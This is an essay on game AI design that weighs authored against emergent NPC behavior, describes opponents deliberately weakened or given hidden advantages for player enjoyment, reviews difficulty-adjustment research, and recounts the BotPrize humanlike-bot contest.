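# Designer Control and Emergent Behavior in Game AI: What Game Characters Teach About Predictable Agents

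## What game characters are for, and what the dispute is about

A non-player character, or NPC, is a video game character controlled by software, such as an enemy soldier, a companion or a shopkeeper. Developers call the software that chooses its actions "game AI", whether it is a dozen hand-written rules or a trained neural network. The people who build NPCs have disagreed for more than twenty years about how much of a character's behavior a developer should decide in advance. Many commercial developers want characters they can predict, adjust and fix, and care little whether the characters are clever. Their opponents, in both universities and studios, argue that players soon tire of fully scripted characters, and that interacting rules produce play no designer would have thought of.

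### Making a character act

While a game runs, the software behind a character repeatedly reads some facts about the game world (where the player stands, whether a shot has just landed nearby), chooses an action and carries it out. The last step is simple. Orkin (2006) points out in *Three States and a Plan*, an account of the shooter *F.E.A.R.*, that characters only ever move around and play animations. A soldier takes cover, for example, by moving to a certain spot and playing a ducking animation there. The hard part is choosing the spot, the animation and when to act.

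A designer, who is often not a programmer, decides what the player should experience. A programmer writes the system that chooses the characters' actions, animators and sound staff supply the movements and voices, and testers play the game to find problems. On *F.E.A.R.*, the designers built rooms with plenty of cover, side entrances and glass to dive through, and they scripted individual characters only for the story. A single programmer was responsible for the AI. Much of the dispute arises because the person who knows which behavior the game needs may be unable to read the code that produces it.

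Programmers have five usual ways of making the choice, ordered roughly from most to least specified by the developer.

A *state machine* is a list of states and the conditions for switching between them, all written by the developer. O'Reilly's *Finite State Machines* gives the ghosts of *Pac-Man* as an example. They roam, chase or flee, and a ghost may switch from chasing to fleeing when the player eats a power pill.

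A *behavior tree* arranges small behaviors in a hierarchy. Its branches determine which behavior below them runs, and its leaves check a condition or perform an action, as the chapter *Behavior Trees* describes. The developer still writes each piece and sets their order of preference.

*Scoring*, which programmers call utility-based AI, computes a number for each option from the current situation, then picks the highest-scoring option or draws at random, with better options more likely. In *Design Patterns for the Configuration of Utility-Based AI* (2012), Dill, Pursel and colleagues make the importance of reloading rise with the cube of the share of ammunition spent. With *r* rounds left in a 28-round magazine, the score is ((28 − *r*)/28)³, which is 0.125 at fourteen rounds, about 0.42 at seven and 0.8 at two. The developer writes the curve, but whether a soldier reloads also depends on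 how taking cover and returning fire score at that moment.

A *planner* needs only goals and actions, each with preconditions and effects. The software searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, instead of following one that someone wrote.

A *learned policy* is a rule for choosing actions that comes out of training. The developer sets up the training situations and the reward, but the rule consists of many numbers that nobody writes by hand. Characters driven by language models belong at this end too.

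The order is approximate. In *What is Game AI?* (2013), the opening chapter of a handbook for professionals, Kevin Dill drew a similar scale from authorial control to sensitivity to the situation. He left behavior trees off it because a leaf of a tree can hold any of the other methods.

### Authored and emergent behavior

Suppose a game has a prison guard who must eat. One developer gives him a timetable that sends him to the canteen at noon and back to the gate by half past. This behavior is *authored*, meaning that a developer specified it for the situation in which it occurs. Another developer writes only that the guard should get food when his hunger passes some level. On most days this guard also goes to the canteen, but if there is bread in the gatehouse, he eats that instead. If the canteen is locked, he robs a prisoner who has an apple, provided that his list of actions includes taking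 things. Nobody wrote a rule about robbing prisoners, so this behavior is *emergent*, meaning that it results from the interaction of other rules, here those about hunger, food and taking. The role-playing game *Oblivion* (2006) became the best-known attempt to fill a world with characters like the second guard.

Orkin explains planning with a similar case, in which Alma, a character from *F.E.A.R.*, is hungry. She can order a pizza if she has the phone number or bake a pie if she has a recipe. If ordering also requires money, the plan may begin with a drive to the bank. If she has neither the number nor a recipe, she has no plan.

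Some developers, such as Stolk (2013) in *Emergent Behaviour*, define emergence as the AI doing something its developer did not foresee. It seems better to separate emergence from surprise. Orkin describes giving a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, to patrol and to kill the enemy. The rat has no attack action, so the planner finds no way to kill anybody and falls back on patrolling. Nobody specified that rats leave the player alone, but anyone who read the rat's list of actions could have predicted it.

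"Predictable" is also ambiguous about who is predicting. *Predictability to the designer* is how well the developer can say in advance what a character will do, and *predictability to the player* is how well a player can learn to foresee it. A character can have either kind without the other.

The ghosts in *Pac-Man* are predictable to their designer but not very predictable to players. Toru Iwatani, the game's designer, said in an interview that one ghost chases Pac-Man directly, another heads for a point a few dots in front of his mouth, the other two move more at random, and all of them attack in waves and then disperse. Mateas (2003) quoted this in *Expressive AI* alongside several descriptions that players had posted online. The players agreed about the chasing ghost but disagreed about how random the others were and whether any of them laid ambushes. None mentioned the waves.

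The prison also provides an example of the reverse case. A player finds that dropping a loaf behind the canteen draws every hungry guard off the wall. Nobody at the studio foresaw this, but within a week anyone who reads the forums can rely on it.

Almost all commercial developers want designers to be able to predict what a character will do, but they differ on whether players should be able to as well. Dill recommends some randomness for many games, so that players cannot foresee and exploit a character's behavior, provided that every option the character might choose is reasonable. He also cites *World of Warcraft*, whose makers deliberately chose heavily scripted, highly predictable opponents, and he thinks neither choice is wrong.

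### The argument for authored behavior

Developers seldom set their case out as a chain of premises. Put that way, it runs:

1. A character exists for the sake of the player's experience, and not in order to win.
2. That experience depends on what the player perceives.
3. The designer must therefore be able to foresee, adjust and repair what the character does.
4. Behavior that nobody foresaw costs more than it adds.
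5. So behavior should mostly be authored.

The first three come from Dill's chapter. He starts with the textbook definition of an intelligent agent as a system that acts to maximize its chance of success, and says that games have a different aim. He compares them to film animation, where Wile E. Coyote spends much of his time doing the opposite of maximizing his success and is still a good character. Dill doesn't equate the experience with fun, since a horror game is meant to frighten players and other games are meant to make them feel powerful. His account of what commercial games are for is hard to dispute, and the other side doesn't dispute it.

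He observes that players want to believe in a character, so when its behavior is broadly sensible they supply reasons for it, often far more elaborate than those in the code. He also observes that a character can reason too well. If the software takes account of things the player cannot see, a carefully chosen action looks random or wrong. A character that changes its mind looks broken, even though people do this all the time. *Creatures*, a game about artificial animals, displayed a puzzled icon at such moments to show that the change was deliberate. In *Less is More*, a conference talk for independent developers, Kimberly Voll said that a character has to be believable but need not be brilliant.

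Dill traces the demand for control to the way designers describe what they want. They use words such as "excitement" or "cool attitude", which nobody knows how to turn into a quantity for a machine to maximize. Developers therefore work by trial and error, testing the character, fixing the worst problem and testing again. Each round goes faster if the programmer understands the whole system well enough to see what else a change will affect. In 2015, Dave Mark, a consultant on game AI, described to the trade publication Game Developer a case in which a designer likes a trained character but wants one action a little more often in one situation. In most systems, the programmer adjusts one or two "knobs" and restarts the game. With a learned policy, the programmer can only retrain it and hope the change appears.

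Ben Sunshine-Hill, an engineer at the software company Havok, argued bluntly for the premise that unforeseen behavior does more harm than good. According to the Game Developers Conference, he leads the technical work on a navigation system that hundreds of games have used. He gave a very short talk at the 2013 conference, in a session of rants. Game Developer's *Why you shouldn't rely on emergent behavior in your game AI* (2015) reports his view that a developer who puts emergence first is not doing the job. He said that emergence becomes a crutch, that developers should know exactly why their characters do what they do, and that players should at best find a character believable, not surprising. This is an experienced man's opinion, not a measurement, and his specialty may have influenced it, since a surprise in navigation usually means a character stuck against a wall. To show that he is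 right, somebody would have to count both the bugs that unforeseen behavior causes and the stories about it that players tell their friends.

Even if all four premises are true, they support the conclusion less strongly than they seem to. They show that designers need behavior they can foresee and adjust. Authoring is one way to get it, and the rat shows that there are others. Dill himself says that a character can be both controllable and sensitive to its situation, though the developer then has to work out how a change will affect the character's choices instead of changing its actions directly.

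Authored behavior can also become hard to control as it grows. Dill concedes that state machines scale badly. He says that the number of switches between states grows exponentially, which is an overstatement. With *n* states there are at most *n*(*n* − 1) switches, but that still allows 90 for ten states and 870 for thirty. Orkin had this problem on an earlier game, *No One Lives Forever 2*. Some of its policemen were out of shape and had to stop for breath during a chase, so the chase logic that all characters shared needed an extra branch for them. When the team decided late in development that characters should switch on the light on entering a dark room, the programmers had to edit the state machine inside every goal. Orkin says that with the planner of *F.E.A.R.*, the same change would have taken one new action and one new precondition. He was presenting his own system and had not made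 that change in it, so the comparison is partly hypothetical, but by his account the less authored design was easier to adjust.

### The case for letting rules interact

Michael Mateas, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, agrees that game AI exists to create an experience for the player, and he adds that it must support human authorship. He wants behavior that a player can read as coming from something with desires of its own. He contrasts this with game physics, the "dead" part of a game. Water in a well-made game splashes, floats some objects and sinks others, and players can understand this without attributing desires to it.

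*AI-Based Game Design*, a report by Eladhari, Sullivan and colleagues from Gotland University and the University of California, Santa Cruz, sharpened this into the claim that systems completely predictable to the player feel mechanical and dead. The report credits Mateas, but the claim is more theirs than his. He wants the *Pac-Man* ghosts to be unpredictable enough to feel alive, but he also counts the enemies in *Space Invaders* as dead, even though they appear to shoot at random. Unpredictability alone is therefore not enough to make characters feel alive; the player must also be able to see a purpose in what they do.

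The complaint is about what players can predict, while the industry argument is about what designers can predict. Iwatani's ghosts satisfy both sides because their rules were short and known to him, and players were still arguing about them decades later.

Eladhari and colleagues want more than this, which is where the real disagreement begins. They regard emergence as an extremely positive quality because it extends what a game can cover. In *Prom Week*, a game about the days before a high-school dance, the player chooses social moves for the characters, and rules about norms and relationships determine the consequences, so more social situations can arise than any writer could script. They also distrust the illusion that Dill recommends. Faked intelligence holds up only until the player starts to probe it, so a game that invites probing needs more than an illusion. This is a fair reply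 to anyone who takes the premise about perception to mean that appearances are enough, because a character that seems intelligent in the first hour may not seem so in the twentieth.

They acknowledge that the designer gives up complete control of the experience, that testing takes much longer, and that nobody can try every strategy a player might use. Their evidence is five of their own games, all still in development when they wrote. It is stronger evidence that such games are possible than that players prefer them.

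Working developers have made the same case. *Letting Go*, a conference panel in the GDC Vault, gathered AI programmers who had persuaded designers to script less, on the ground that constraining characters too much can do more harm than good. A current example is *Arc Raiders*, a shooter with large walking robots. Martin Singh-Blom, who leads machine-learning research at its studio, Embark, told 80 Level in *Inside the Magic of Machine Learning That Powers Enemy AI* that the team wanted emergent play from early on because it gives players a reason to return. Machine learning controls less of the robots' behavior than many players suppose. A behavior tree determines when a robot moves forward, and a trained policy places its feet and takes it over or around a box. Even so, one robot turned up inside a dome that the developers had not known it could enter, and they still don't know how it got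 there. Singh-Blom enjoys such moments. The walking system took five to ten people several years, and the studio nearly cut it more than once because the movement did not look good enough. He says it survived because the designers believed in the play it produced.

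## Opponents that are weak or cheat on purpose

The argument for authored behavior assumes that a character exists for the player's experience, not to win. Developers act on that assumption when they give an enemy bad aim or make it wait while another attacks. Many also do what looks like the opposite and give opponents money, information or speed that the rules deny to the player.

In some games a program wins too easily for people to enjoy playing against it. In *Intelligent Mistakes*, Mick West (2009) recalled his first commercial game, a snooker simulation he had written twenty years earlier. The computer opponent potted the most valuable ball it could, which was easy because the program had the exact position of every ball. That suited the hardest setting. For the easy setting, West added a random error to the angle of each shot, but near the end of the project the client still complained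 that the computer played too well.

West's article, which also appeared in Game Developer, compares the developer's task to throwing a match in sport, where one side loses through deliberate errors that look natural. Sports fans despise this because they expect both sides to try equally hard. West thinks no such equality is possible between a human brain and a machine that performs a billion calculations a second, so the developer's job is to arrange the computer's mistakes to maintain the illusion of parity.

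### Holding an opponent back

Lars Lidén, a game programmer, listed eleven ways for a character to be stupid, and Laird and Jamin reproduced the list for their University of Michigan students in *Artificial Intelligence and Computer Games*. Most of the list concerns shooters, where software could in principle hit the player with every bullet from the moment he appeared.

The simplest remedy is bad aim. The program calculates the exact direction to the player, then shifts the shot by a random angle. According to the list, enemies in the shooter *Half-Life* had a spread of as much as 40 degrees. A player half a meter wide, standing ten meters away, fills about 2.9 degrees of an enemy's view. If shots scatter evenly over 40 degrees horizontally, about one in fourteen hits. A developer can also let the spread shrink while the enemy keeps the player in sight. At 10 degrees more than a quarter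 of the shots hit, and at 2.9 degrees all of them do, so the danger of standing in the open grows gradually and the player has time to notice. Lidén's reason for bad aim is that a lot of gunfire keeps the player moving and the tension high, even though little of it does harm.

Lidén also advises that an enemy should never shoot at first sight. It should run for cover or look for a good firing position, which gives the player time to react and a visible reason for the delay. Its first shot should miss, because sudden heavy damage from an unseen enemy feels like a trick. An enemy might also stop moving before it attacks, or respond slowly to an attack from behind. Lidén's most manipulative suggestion is to press the player hard until he is nearly dead and then ease off, so he believes he has fought his way out.

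In another of Lidén's methods, which he calls attacking "kung-fu" style, many enemies surround the player but only a couple attack at a time. Before an enemy attacks, the software checks how many are already attacking. If the number is below the maximum, the enemy joins in. Otherwise it circles, reloads or changes position until an attacker dies or withdraws.

Suppose eight enemies each deal 5 damage a second to a player with 100 health. Together they kill him in 2.5 seconds, but if only two may attack at a time, he lasts 10 seconds. The gap widens if he fights back and kills one enemy every 1.25 seconds. Without a limit, he dies after about 2.7 seconds, having killed two. With a limit of two, and a new attacker replacing each dead one at once, he kills all eight and finishes with about 6 health. With a limit of three, he dies after about 6.7 seconds with three enemies still standing. A designer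 can change this limit without changing anything else in the game, but raising it by one can make the player lose a fight he would have won.

Some action games give each enemy a weight and limit the total weight of those attacking at once. If the total must stay below 10, a troll weighing 6 can attack alongside one soldier weighing 3, but not two. The right limit depends on what the fight is for. A tutorial on the programming site Tuts+ contrasts *Batman: Arkham Asylum*, where enemies wait to attack and give plenty of warning, with *Dark Souls*, where they keep out of each other's way but readily mob the player.

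Players forgive a missed shot more readily than a senseless one, which limits how a designer can weaken an opponent. Jon Shafer (2012), drawing on his experience as lead designer of the strategy game *Civilization V*, wrote in *The Recipe for Good AI* that players call an AI bad, and permanently lose faith in it, after a single blunder such as letting a wounded unit escape its strongest one. They don't call it bad for failing to carry out a flawless pincer movement. In the handbook *Game AI Pro*, Dill uses "artificial stupidity" for errors a developer must avoid, such as walking into walls or ignoring a player who is shooting, whereas Lidén uses the phrase in his list as the name of a method. Lidén also thinks that unplanned mistakes break the realism, and he recommends giving characters a reaction to cover them. For example, an enemy whose grenade bounces back to his feet looks foolish if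 he just stands there, but a shout of alarm makes him seem human.

### Helping an opponent keep up

In strategy games, the computer is more often too weak than too strong. Shafer says that managing many scouts at once is trivial for software, while launching a three-pronged invasion in exactly 27 turns is nearly impossible. Soren Johnson, a designer and programmer of *Civilization IV*, writes in the Game Developer column *Our Cheatin' Hearts* (2009) that turn-based games remove the computer's speed advantage, because human players can think for as long as they like. He concludes that where both sides face the same problem, the computer often has to cheat just to compete. In *AI Fallibility And The Chick Parabola* (2010), he argues that designers should fit their games to what the AI can manage.

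The usual cheat is to give computer opponents a resource advantage. In the *Civilization* series, they need fewer resources for units, buildings and technologies as the difficulty level rises, and at the lowest levels they need more than the human player does. An opponent that needs 20 percent less gets five units from the resources that would normally produce four, but uses them no better.

Game characters can also cheat by using hidden information. Software can read the player's position or the location of ammunition directly from the game's memory, so developers must do extra work to stop a character from using information it could not have seen. Lidén lists this kind of cheating first among the things to avoid, reasoning that players notice it, but writes in the same slides that cheating is fine if the user can't detect it. Both pieces of advice depend on what players perceive, and they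 differ only over how much players will notice.

Racing games use catch-up speed, or "rubber-banding", which makes rivals speed up when they fall behind the player and slow down when they get ahead. In a simple version, a rival's speed is *b* + *kg*, where *b* is its normal speed, *g* is the player's lead in meters and *k* sets the strength of the band. If the player drives at a steady speed *p*, his lead settles at (*p* − *b*)/*k*, because at that distance the rival is going as fast as he is. If *b* is 50 meters a second, *p* is 55 and *k* is 0.1 per second, his lead never grows beyond 50 meters, which is less than a second of driving. Without the band, he would be 900 meters ahead after three minutes. The race stays close, but the player loses most of the lead his skill would have given him, and one spin near the finish can make him lose a race he has dominated.

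### Cheats that players forgive

Johnson recalls that the discounts in *Civilization* never made players very angry. Their effect in any one turn was too small to notice, and players who looked into the details usually understood the need for them. Players did resent two other cheats in the original game. Computer opponents could create free units in parts of the map the player could not see, and they occasionally received a complete Wonder, a great building that takes many turns to build and that only one civilization can own. Players accepted losing a Wonder to an opponent with steady discounts but not to one that got it instantly, although the loss was the same.

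Openness can also help. *Mario Kart* gives better items to drivers who are further back, and Johnson says this doesn't feel like cheating because everyone can see how it works and benefit from it. Players can also suspect cheating where there is none. In *Puzzle Quest*, the player and the computer take turns removing matched pieces from a board, and new pieces fall in from out of sight. Johnson puts the chance that three new pieces match at around 2 percent. At that rate, a computer opponent that removes 35 sets of three has an even chance of getting at least one free match. Many players took such luck for cheating, despite the developers' repeated denials. Johnson recommended cheating in the human's favor, by letting only the player get lucky matches and openly giving the opponent better equipment to compensate.

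Sid Meier, the creator of *Civilization*, similarly adjusted the odds of battle in *Civilization Revolution*. Shacknews' *Sid Meier and Rob Pardo on Probability and Player Psychology* reports his account at the 2010 Game Developers Conference. The game showed each side's strength before a fight, for example 1.5 against 0.5. At these three-to-one odds the player should lose a quarter of the time, but testers expected to win every time. They accepted an occasional defeat at two to one, but not at twenty to ten, which is the same ratio. *The Psychology of Game Design*, another report of the talk, reports that they didn't complain about winning when the odds were three to one against them. Meier changed the calculation so that players with strong odds won more often than the displayed strengths implied, and so that earlier defeats raised a player's chance of winning.

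In remarks printed by VentureBeat (2010), Meier concluded that player psychology "has nothing to do with rational thought". That may be unfair to the testers. The screen showed each army's strength, and it is reasonable to expect an army three times as strong as its enemy to win nearly every time. Even the complaint about twenty to ten makes sense if the numbers stand for soldiers. If soldiers duel one at a time, with even odds and the loser dropping out, two beat one 75 percent of the time, but twenty beat ten about 97 percent of the time, because luck evens out over many duels. The testers may have reasoned soundly about war without understanding Meier's formula. Only their silence when they won against the odds clearly suggests a bias in their own favor.

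All this comes from developers' memories. An attendee writing for the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, described Meier's keynote as a set of anecdotes in which a tester makes a more or less boneheaded criticism and the game improves because of it. Neither Meier nor Johnson reported how many players complained. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a story about experience points, not opponents, that Rob Pardo of Blizzard told at the same conference. Test players of *World of Warcraft* earned full experience points at first and half after some time, and they hated it. Blizzard then relabeled the rates as 200 and 100 percent and doubled the points needed for each level. Players loved the new version, although the arithmetic was identical. This supports Johnson's view that presentation matters apart from the numbers, but it doesn't show which kinds of cheating by opponents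 players will forgive.

### Players who want a proper contest

The premise arguably holds only for some genres. The hero of a shooter is meant to defeat an army, but people playing racing or strategy games want to beat opponents who are trying to win. At a developers' conference, Iain Gilfeather, lead gameplay programmer at Disney's Black Rock Studio, called rubber-banding in racing games unfair and no fun, as GamesIndustry.biz reported in *Rubber banding is "not fair and not fun"*. According to MCV, he said that players want to race by the same rules as their opponents, and that if they see rivals adjusting to them they feel they are "only along for the ride".

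But his studio did not let the best driver win. For its off-road racing game *Pure* it used "race scripting", in which designers draft how a race should develop and the software hides the management. According to an article from the studio in Game Developer, the aims were to spread out the field, keep rivals close and avoid punishing the player too much for mistakes. Gilfeather complained that rubber-banding "breaks the illusion of fairness", but he was promoting his studio's method, which replaced a clumsy illusion with a better one.

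Johnson's team tried equal rules in the *Civilization* strategy games and found that they did not make players feel fairly treated. In the original *Civilization*, computer opponents declared war on a human who was leading by 1900 AD. Players felt that the computers were ganging up on them, although most would have done the same to a human leader. For *Civilization III*, the team made computer opponents ignore whether a rival was human in diplomacy. The computer opponents also traded as a shrewd human would, selling technology to poor neighbors for whatever gold they had. Soon the computer civilizations were all at about the same level, and players accused them of running a cartel. In *Civilization IV*, the team deliberately crippled trade between computer opponents, and these unequal rules worked better.

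Johnson's 2008 conference talk, *Playing to Lose*, contrasts "good" AI with "fun" AI. According to *Good AI, but always Fun AI*, Kartones' blog post on the talk, a good AI may play too well for anyone to beat, while a fun AI lets players win if they are skilled or have chosen an easy level. Johnson places *Civilization* between the two. Its players want to outwit an opponent that seems to be trying to win, and an opponent that visibly loses on purpose spoils this. But Shafer observes that even people who want a serious challenge would not enjoy losing every time.

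The objection therefore succeeds against one reading of the premise. If "not there to win" means that an opponent should hold back during play, whether the premise is true depends on the genre and the player. Someone practicing against the computer for a tournament gains nothing from an opponent that eases off when he is in trouble. If it means that an opponent's victory matters only for what it does for the player, the premise holds for a practice opponent too. That reading is nearly true by definition for a commercial game, so a designer can't use it to decide how strong a particular opponent should be.

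### Looking for the right difficulty

Researchers have tried to let software set the difficulty. *Dynamic difficulty adjustment* changes a game while it runs, according to how well the player is doing, to keep it neither too easy nor too hard. Rubber-banding is a crude form of it. *Minibal* (2026) makes balanced play the agents' objective and measures balance by how close their win and loss rates are against a pool of opponents. It does not need a model of the opponent, whereas many earlier methods needed a history of the player's behavior before they could match the player's level.

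But an even record of wins and losses does not guarantee that the player enjoys the game. *Atari Games Challenge* (2026) separates objective difficulty, the probability that a player fails a task, from subjective difficulty, the player's own view of how he did, which only he can report. Very few studies have examined how the two are related. They can differ widely, as when Meier's testers saw a 25 percent risk of defeat as no risk at all.

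There is little direct evidence that adjustment pleases players. *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System* (2025) compared fighting-game opponents selected to suit each player with opponents drawn at random from the same collection. Players rated the selected opponents higher for enjoyment and suitable difficulty, but the study had only six participants and no significance tests. Players may also object to the adjustment itself. *Human-Computer Interaction with Adaptable & Adaptive Motion-based Games for Health* (2020) cites work by Gerling and colleagues on how visible boosts to trailing drivers, which help make *Mario Kart* inviting for beginners, can seem unfair to advanced players. Johnson's remedy of openness may therefore suit players who receive the help better than those it puts at a disadvantage.

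Disclosing an opponent's strength also has mixed effects. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) studied what happens when players of the strategy game *StarCraft II* learn that the computer is better than any human. The information could reduce suspicion of cheating, but experienced players took it as confirmation that they could not win and turned to lesser goals, such as delaying their defeat. Much of this evidence comes from simulated players with invented personalities. The study also had 32 human participants, and the paper reports that they relied too heavily on what the researchers had told them about the system.

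Computer opponents may have a handicap that adjusting their strength can't remove. Ito (2026), in *Game AI Not Fun?*, pooled nine studies and found that people responded more favorably to human opponents than to computer ones, by an average of 0.63 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.94). The measures ranged from questionnaires to facial muscle activity. Ito attributes the difference to simply knowing that the opponent is a computer, but the data support this less firmly than the paper suggests. Fourteen of the 25 measurements, including the five largest effects, come from two studies in which participants actually played a human in one condition and software in the other, so the opponents may also have played differently. Three experiments that recorded whether people wanted a rematch after a logic task found little or no difference. Ito lists the opponent's strength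 among the factors that these studies have not fully explored, so a designer choosing between two attackers and three still has to test the choice by watching people play.

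## Believability, intelligence and the BotPrize competition

For most game characters, the useful question to ask playtesters is whether they believed in the character. *Believability* is the degree to which players accept a character as a creature with aims of its own. Researchers also use the word in a narrower sense. *Automatable Evaluation Method Oriented toward Behaviour Believability for Video Games* (2010) distinguishes playing a role well from passing for a human player, and adopts the second meaning. That meaning is easier to test, because a person either was or wasn't at the controls, but it excludes most game characters, which players aren't supposed to mistake for other players.

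### Skill, human resemblance and intelligence

A game character can be believable without seeming to be controlled by a human. A dog that sniffs at a door, hears its owner and runs to him can be believable, though no player thinks a person is controlling it. A real person controlling a medieval shopkeeper, however, may spend the afternoon jumping on the counter, which is typical of human players but makes the shopkeeper unbelievable. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026), a study of exercise partners, found the same distinction outside games. Participants rarely mistook the software for a person but readily accepted it as a believable AI partner. They stopped believing in it when it ignored their circumstances, for example by insisting on a walk that they had good reason not to take.

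Skill is also distinct from believability. A villager who cannot fight can still be believable, while a marksman who never misses may stop seeming like a person. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) reports that judges strongly associate pixel-perfect aim with software, and that removing this precision often leaves an opponent too weak to be convincing.

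They also describe a case that shows how intelligence differs from believability. In *Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift*, a game about small squads, the computer had two soldiers left and its human opponent had one. One of the computer's soldiers stood in the other's line of fire, but the computer fired anyway, killed both him and the enemy, and won. The move was good under the rules, but human players rarely make it because they don't like shooting their own side. Conversely, a rabbit that runs from every noise needs hardly any intelligence to be believable.

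The Turing test similarly confuses believability with intelligence. In the test, a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, points out that the test discourages high intelligence, since a machine that does difficult arithmetic instantly reveals that it is a machine.

### The 2008 contest

In December 2008, Philip Hingston, a computer scientist at Edith Cowan University in Perth, held the first BotPrize, a Turing test for *bots*, programs that take the place of a player. A games entrepreneur he had approached about working together had told him that game AI was "a solved problem", and he hoped a contest would produce techniques that developers wanted. A bot passes if it appears human, whatever its internal mechanism. In *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots*, Hingston (2009) does not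 claim that a bot that passes is intelligent. On this he agreed with the developers, who care about what the player perceives.

The contest used *Unreal Tournament 2004*, a shooter in which players hunt one another around an arena and return shortly after being killed. Each ten-minute match had a judge, a bot and a human "confederate". Hingston told the confederates to play normally, and they competed for a small cash prize. The five judges each met all five bots and all five confederates once. After each match, the judge rated both opponents from 0 (a bot that was not very humanlike) to 4 (a human). A bot passed if four of the five judges gave it a 4. The studio 2K Australia, which sponsored the contest, offered 7,000 Australian dollars for a pass and 2,000 for the most humanlike bot if none passed.

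Hingston tried to make judges rely only on behavior. He gave all the characters the same body and random names, switched off chat, and cut weapon damage to a fifth so that judges had longer to watch. The bots received messages about what was in view, what they had heard and where items lay, rather than seeing the screen. He also removed the usual hints to bots about good places for an ambush.

No bot passed the test. Every human ranked above every bot, with average ratings from 2.8 to 4 for the humans and from 0.4 to 2.4 for the bots, though two of the five humans also failed. Students in Prague made the best bot, AMIS, by weakening a strong bot so that it occasionally stood still or failed to jump in a fight. ISC, from Singapore, killed more opponents than any other player, human or machine, but ranked eighth of ten for humanness.

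The judges' comments suggest that they identified bots by a lack of aggression and by blunders such as getting stuck on a wall, and humans by sound tactics and signs that the player was adapting to them. Hingston suspects that aggression mattered because it suggests determination, which would bring his test closer to believability in the wider sense. Very good aim looked mechanical to the judges. They also treated predictability as a sign of a bot, but were often wrong. One judge, a prominent AI researcher but a poor player, reasoned that an opponent he had beaten must be a bot: "Any human should beat me." Hingston concedes that these explanations are only hypotheses, because each player received just five ratings.

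### How UT^2 and MirrorBot won

The organizers later moved the judging into the match. By 2012, all the players, including the bots, carried a "judging gun" and used it to tag opponents as human or bot. A player's humanness score was the percentage of tags that said "human", and the grand prize went to any bot that scored above 50. The first bots to do so, both in 2012, were UT^2, from the University of Texas at Austin, and MirrorBot, by Mihai Polceanu, a doctoral student in Brest. Polceanu's paper *MirrorBot* calls the bot's score a record for the contest. The contest returned in 2014 with a harder scoring system.

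| Year | How judges decided | Needed to pass | Best bots | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Ratings after each match | "Human" from 4 of 5 judges | AMIS and ISC, 2 of 5 judges each | 3 of 5 passed |
| 2012 | Tags during play | More than 50% | MirrorBot 52.2%, UT^2 51.9% | 40% on average |
| 2014 | Opponents' and spectators' verdicts, averaged | 50% | MirrorBot 46.7%, NizorBot 41.2% | 37.1% to 49.7% |

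The human average for 2012 comes from the contest's announcement, which Slashdot reprinted. The third-placed bot that year scored 36 percent, according to *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, the winning Texas team's own summary by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen.

UT^2 worked through a list of behaviors in a fixed order of priority, much like a behavior tree. Getting unstuck came first, then collecting valuable items, judging, fighting and chasing, with wandering near the bottom. For fighting, the team evolved a neural network, a set of adjustable numbers that turned readings about walls and opponents into a choice of movement. Over successive generations, they favored networks that dealt more damage, took less and hit fewer walls. Without limits, this process produces perfect aim. The team told TechSpot that they therefore made the bot's aim worse when it moved fast or fired from far away, so that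 evolution could improve the bot only within human limits.

UT^2 replayed the recorded paths of human players to explore and to free itself when it got stuck. The team had recorded these paths in each arena and indexed them by the nearest point on the map, so the bot could look up one that passed close by. If the recording ran out, it chose another, and if there was none nearby, it used ordinary pathfinding. With the recordings, it got stuck less often, which was one of the blunders that had given bots away in 2008. UT^2 also imitated human judging by using the judging gun on other players as a person would.

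MirrorBot had an ordinary mode and a copying mode. Polceanu, Mora and colleagues (2016) explain in *The Believability Gene in Virtual Bots* that in the ordinary mode the bot looked toward the second point ahead on its path, so it seemed to anticipate corners, and strayed a little from each point to avoid running in straight lines. It switched to copying when it met an opponent who was not attacking it with a dangerous weapon. It recorded that player's movements, aim, jumps, crouches and shots and played them back after a delay about as long as a person's reaction time, so a judge who jumped to test it saw it jump too. It reversed left and right, and forward and backward, so that it kept its distance like a reflection.

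Both winners mixed authored and emergent behavior. UT^2's developers wrote its priorities by hand and evolved its combat movements. MirrorBot's simple rules combined into complex behavior, but Polceanu and colleagues say that its creator spent a long time tuning them and would find them cumbersome to adapt to other settings.

### What a score above 50 percent means

UT^2's score rested on 27 judgments and MirrorBot's on 23, which works out to 14 and 12 "human" tags. With one fewer "human" tag, either bot would have scored about 48 percent and missed the prize. Even if the judgments were independent, samples this small are compatible with true rates from about a third to 70 percent. The University of Texas at Austin (2012) reported that UT^2 had won another humanlike-bot contest earlier that year, so its high ranking was probably not luck, although its passing the prize threshold may have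 been.

The pass mark is harder to defend. If a judge must pick which of two players is human, a perfect imitation is picked half the time, so 50 percent is a natural target. BotPrize judges never had to make that choice. In 2008 they could call both opponents human or neither, and Hingston set the pass mark at 80 percent because a real person could in principle score 100. In 2012, real people averaged 40 percent, so a bot that played exactly like them would have scored about the same and failed.

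The winning bots therefore showed more of what judges took for signs of humanity than the human players did. The University of Texas at Austin's *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary* (2012) reported that the university's bot had convinced the judges it was more humanlike than half of its human competitors. Its success also shows that the judges were poor at recognizing people.

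Part of the problem may be that the humans being scored were also judges, whereas the 2008 confederates only had to win. A player with a judging gun has reasons to stand still, stare at a stranger and fire a weapon that does no harm, and people seldom play like that. This same behavior also triggered MirrorBot's copying.

Polceanu and colleagues, who built the two leading bots of 2014, rejected the 50 percent threshold because none of that year's four humans reached it. They also found that scores depended heavily on who was judging. Opponents in the match gave humans an average of 16.6 percent and bots 12.8 percent, while outside observers gave them 68 and 63.6 percent. In one low-gravity arena, even the humans looked like bots because everyone spent most of the time gliding through the air. The researchers recommend comparing bots with the humans in the same match. On that measure, the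 humans of 2014 led by about four points from either viewpoint, although with only ten players this is weak evidence of a difference.

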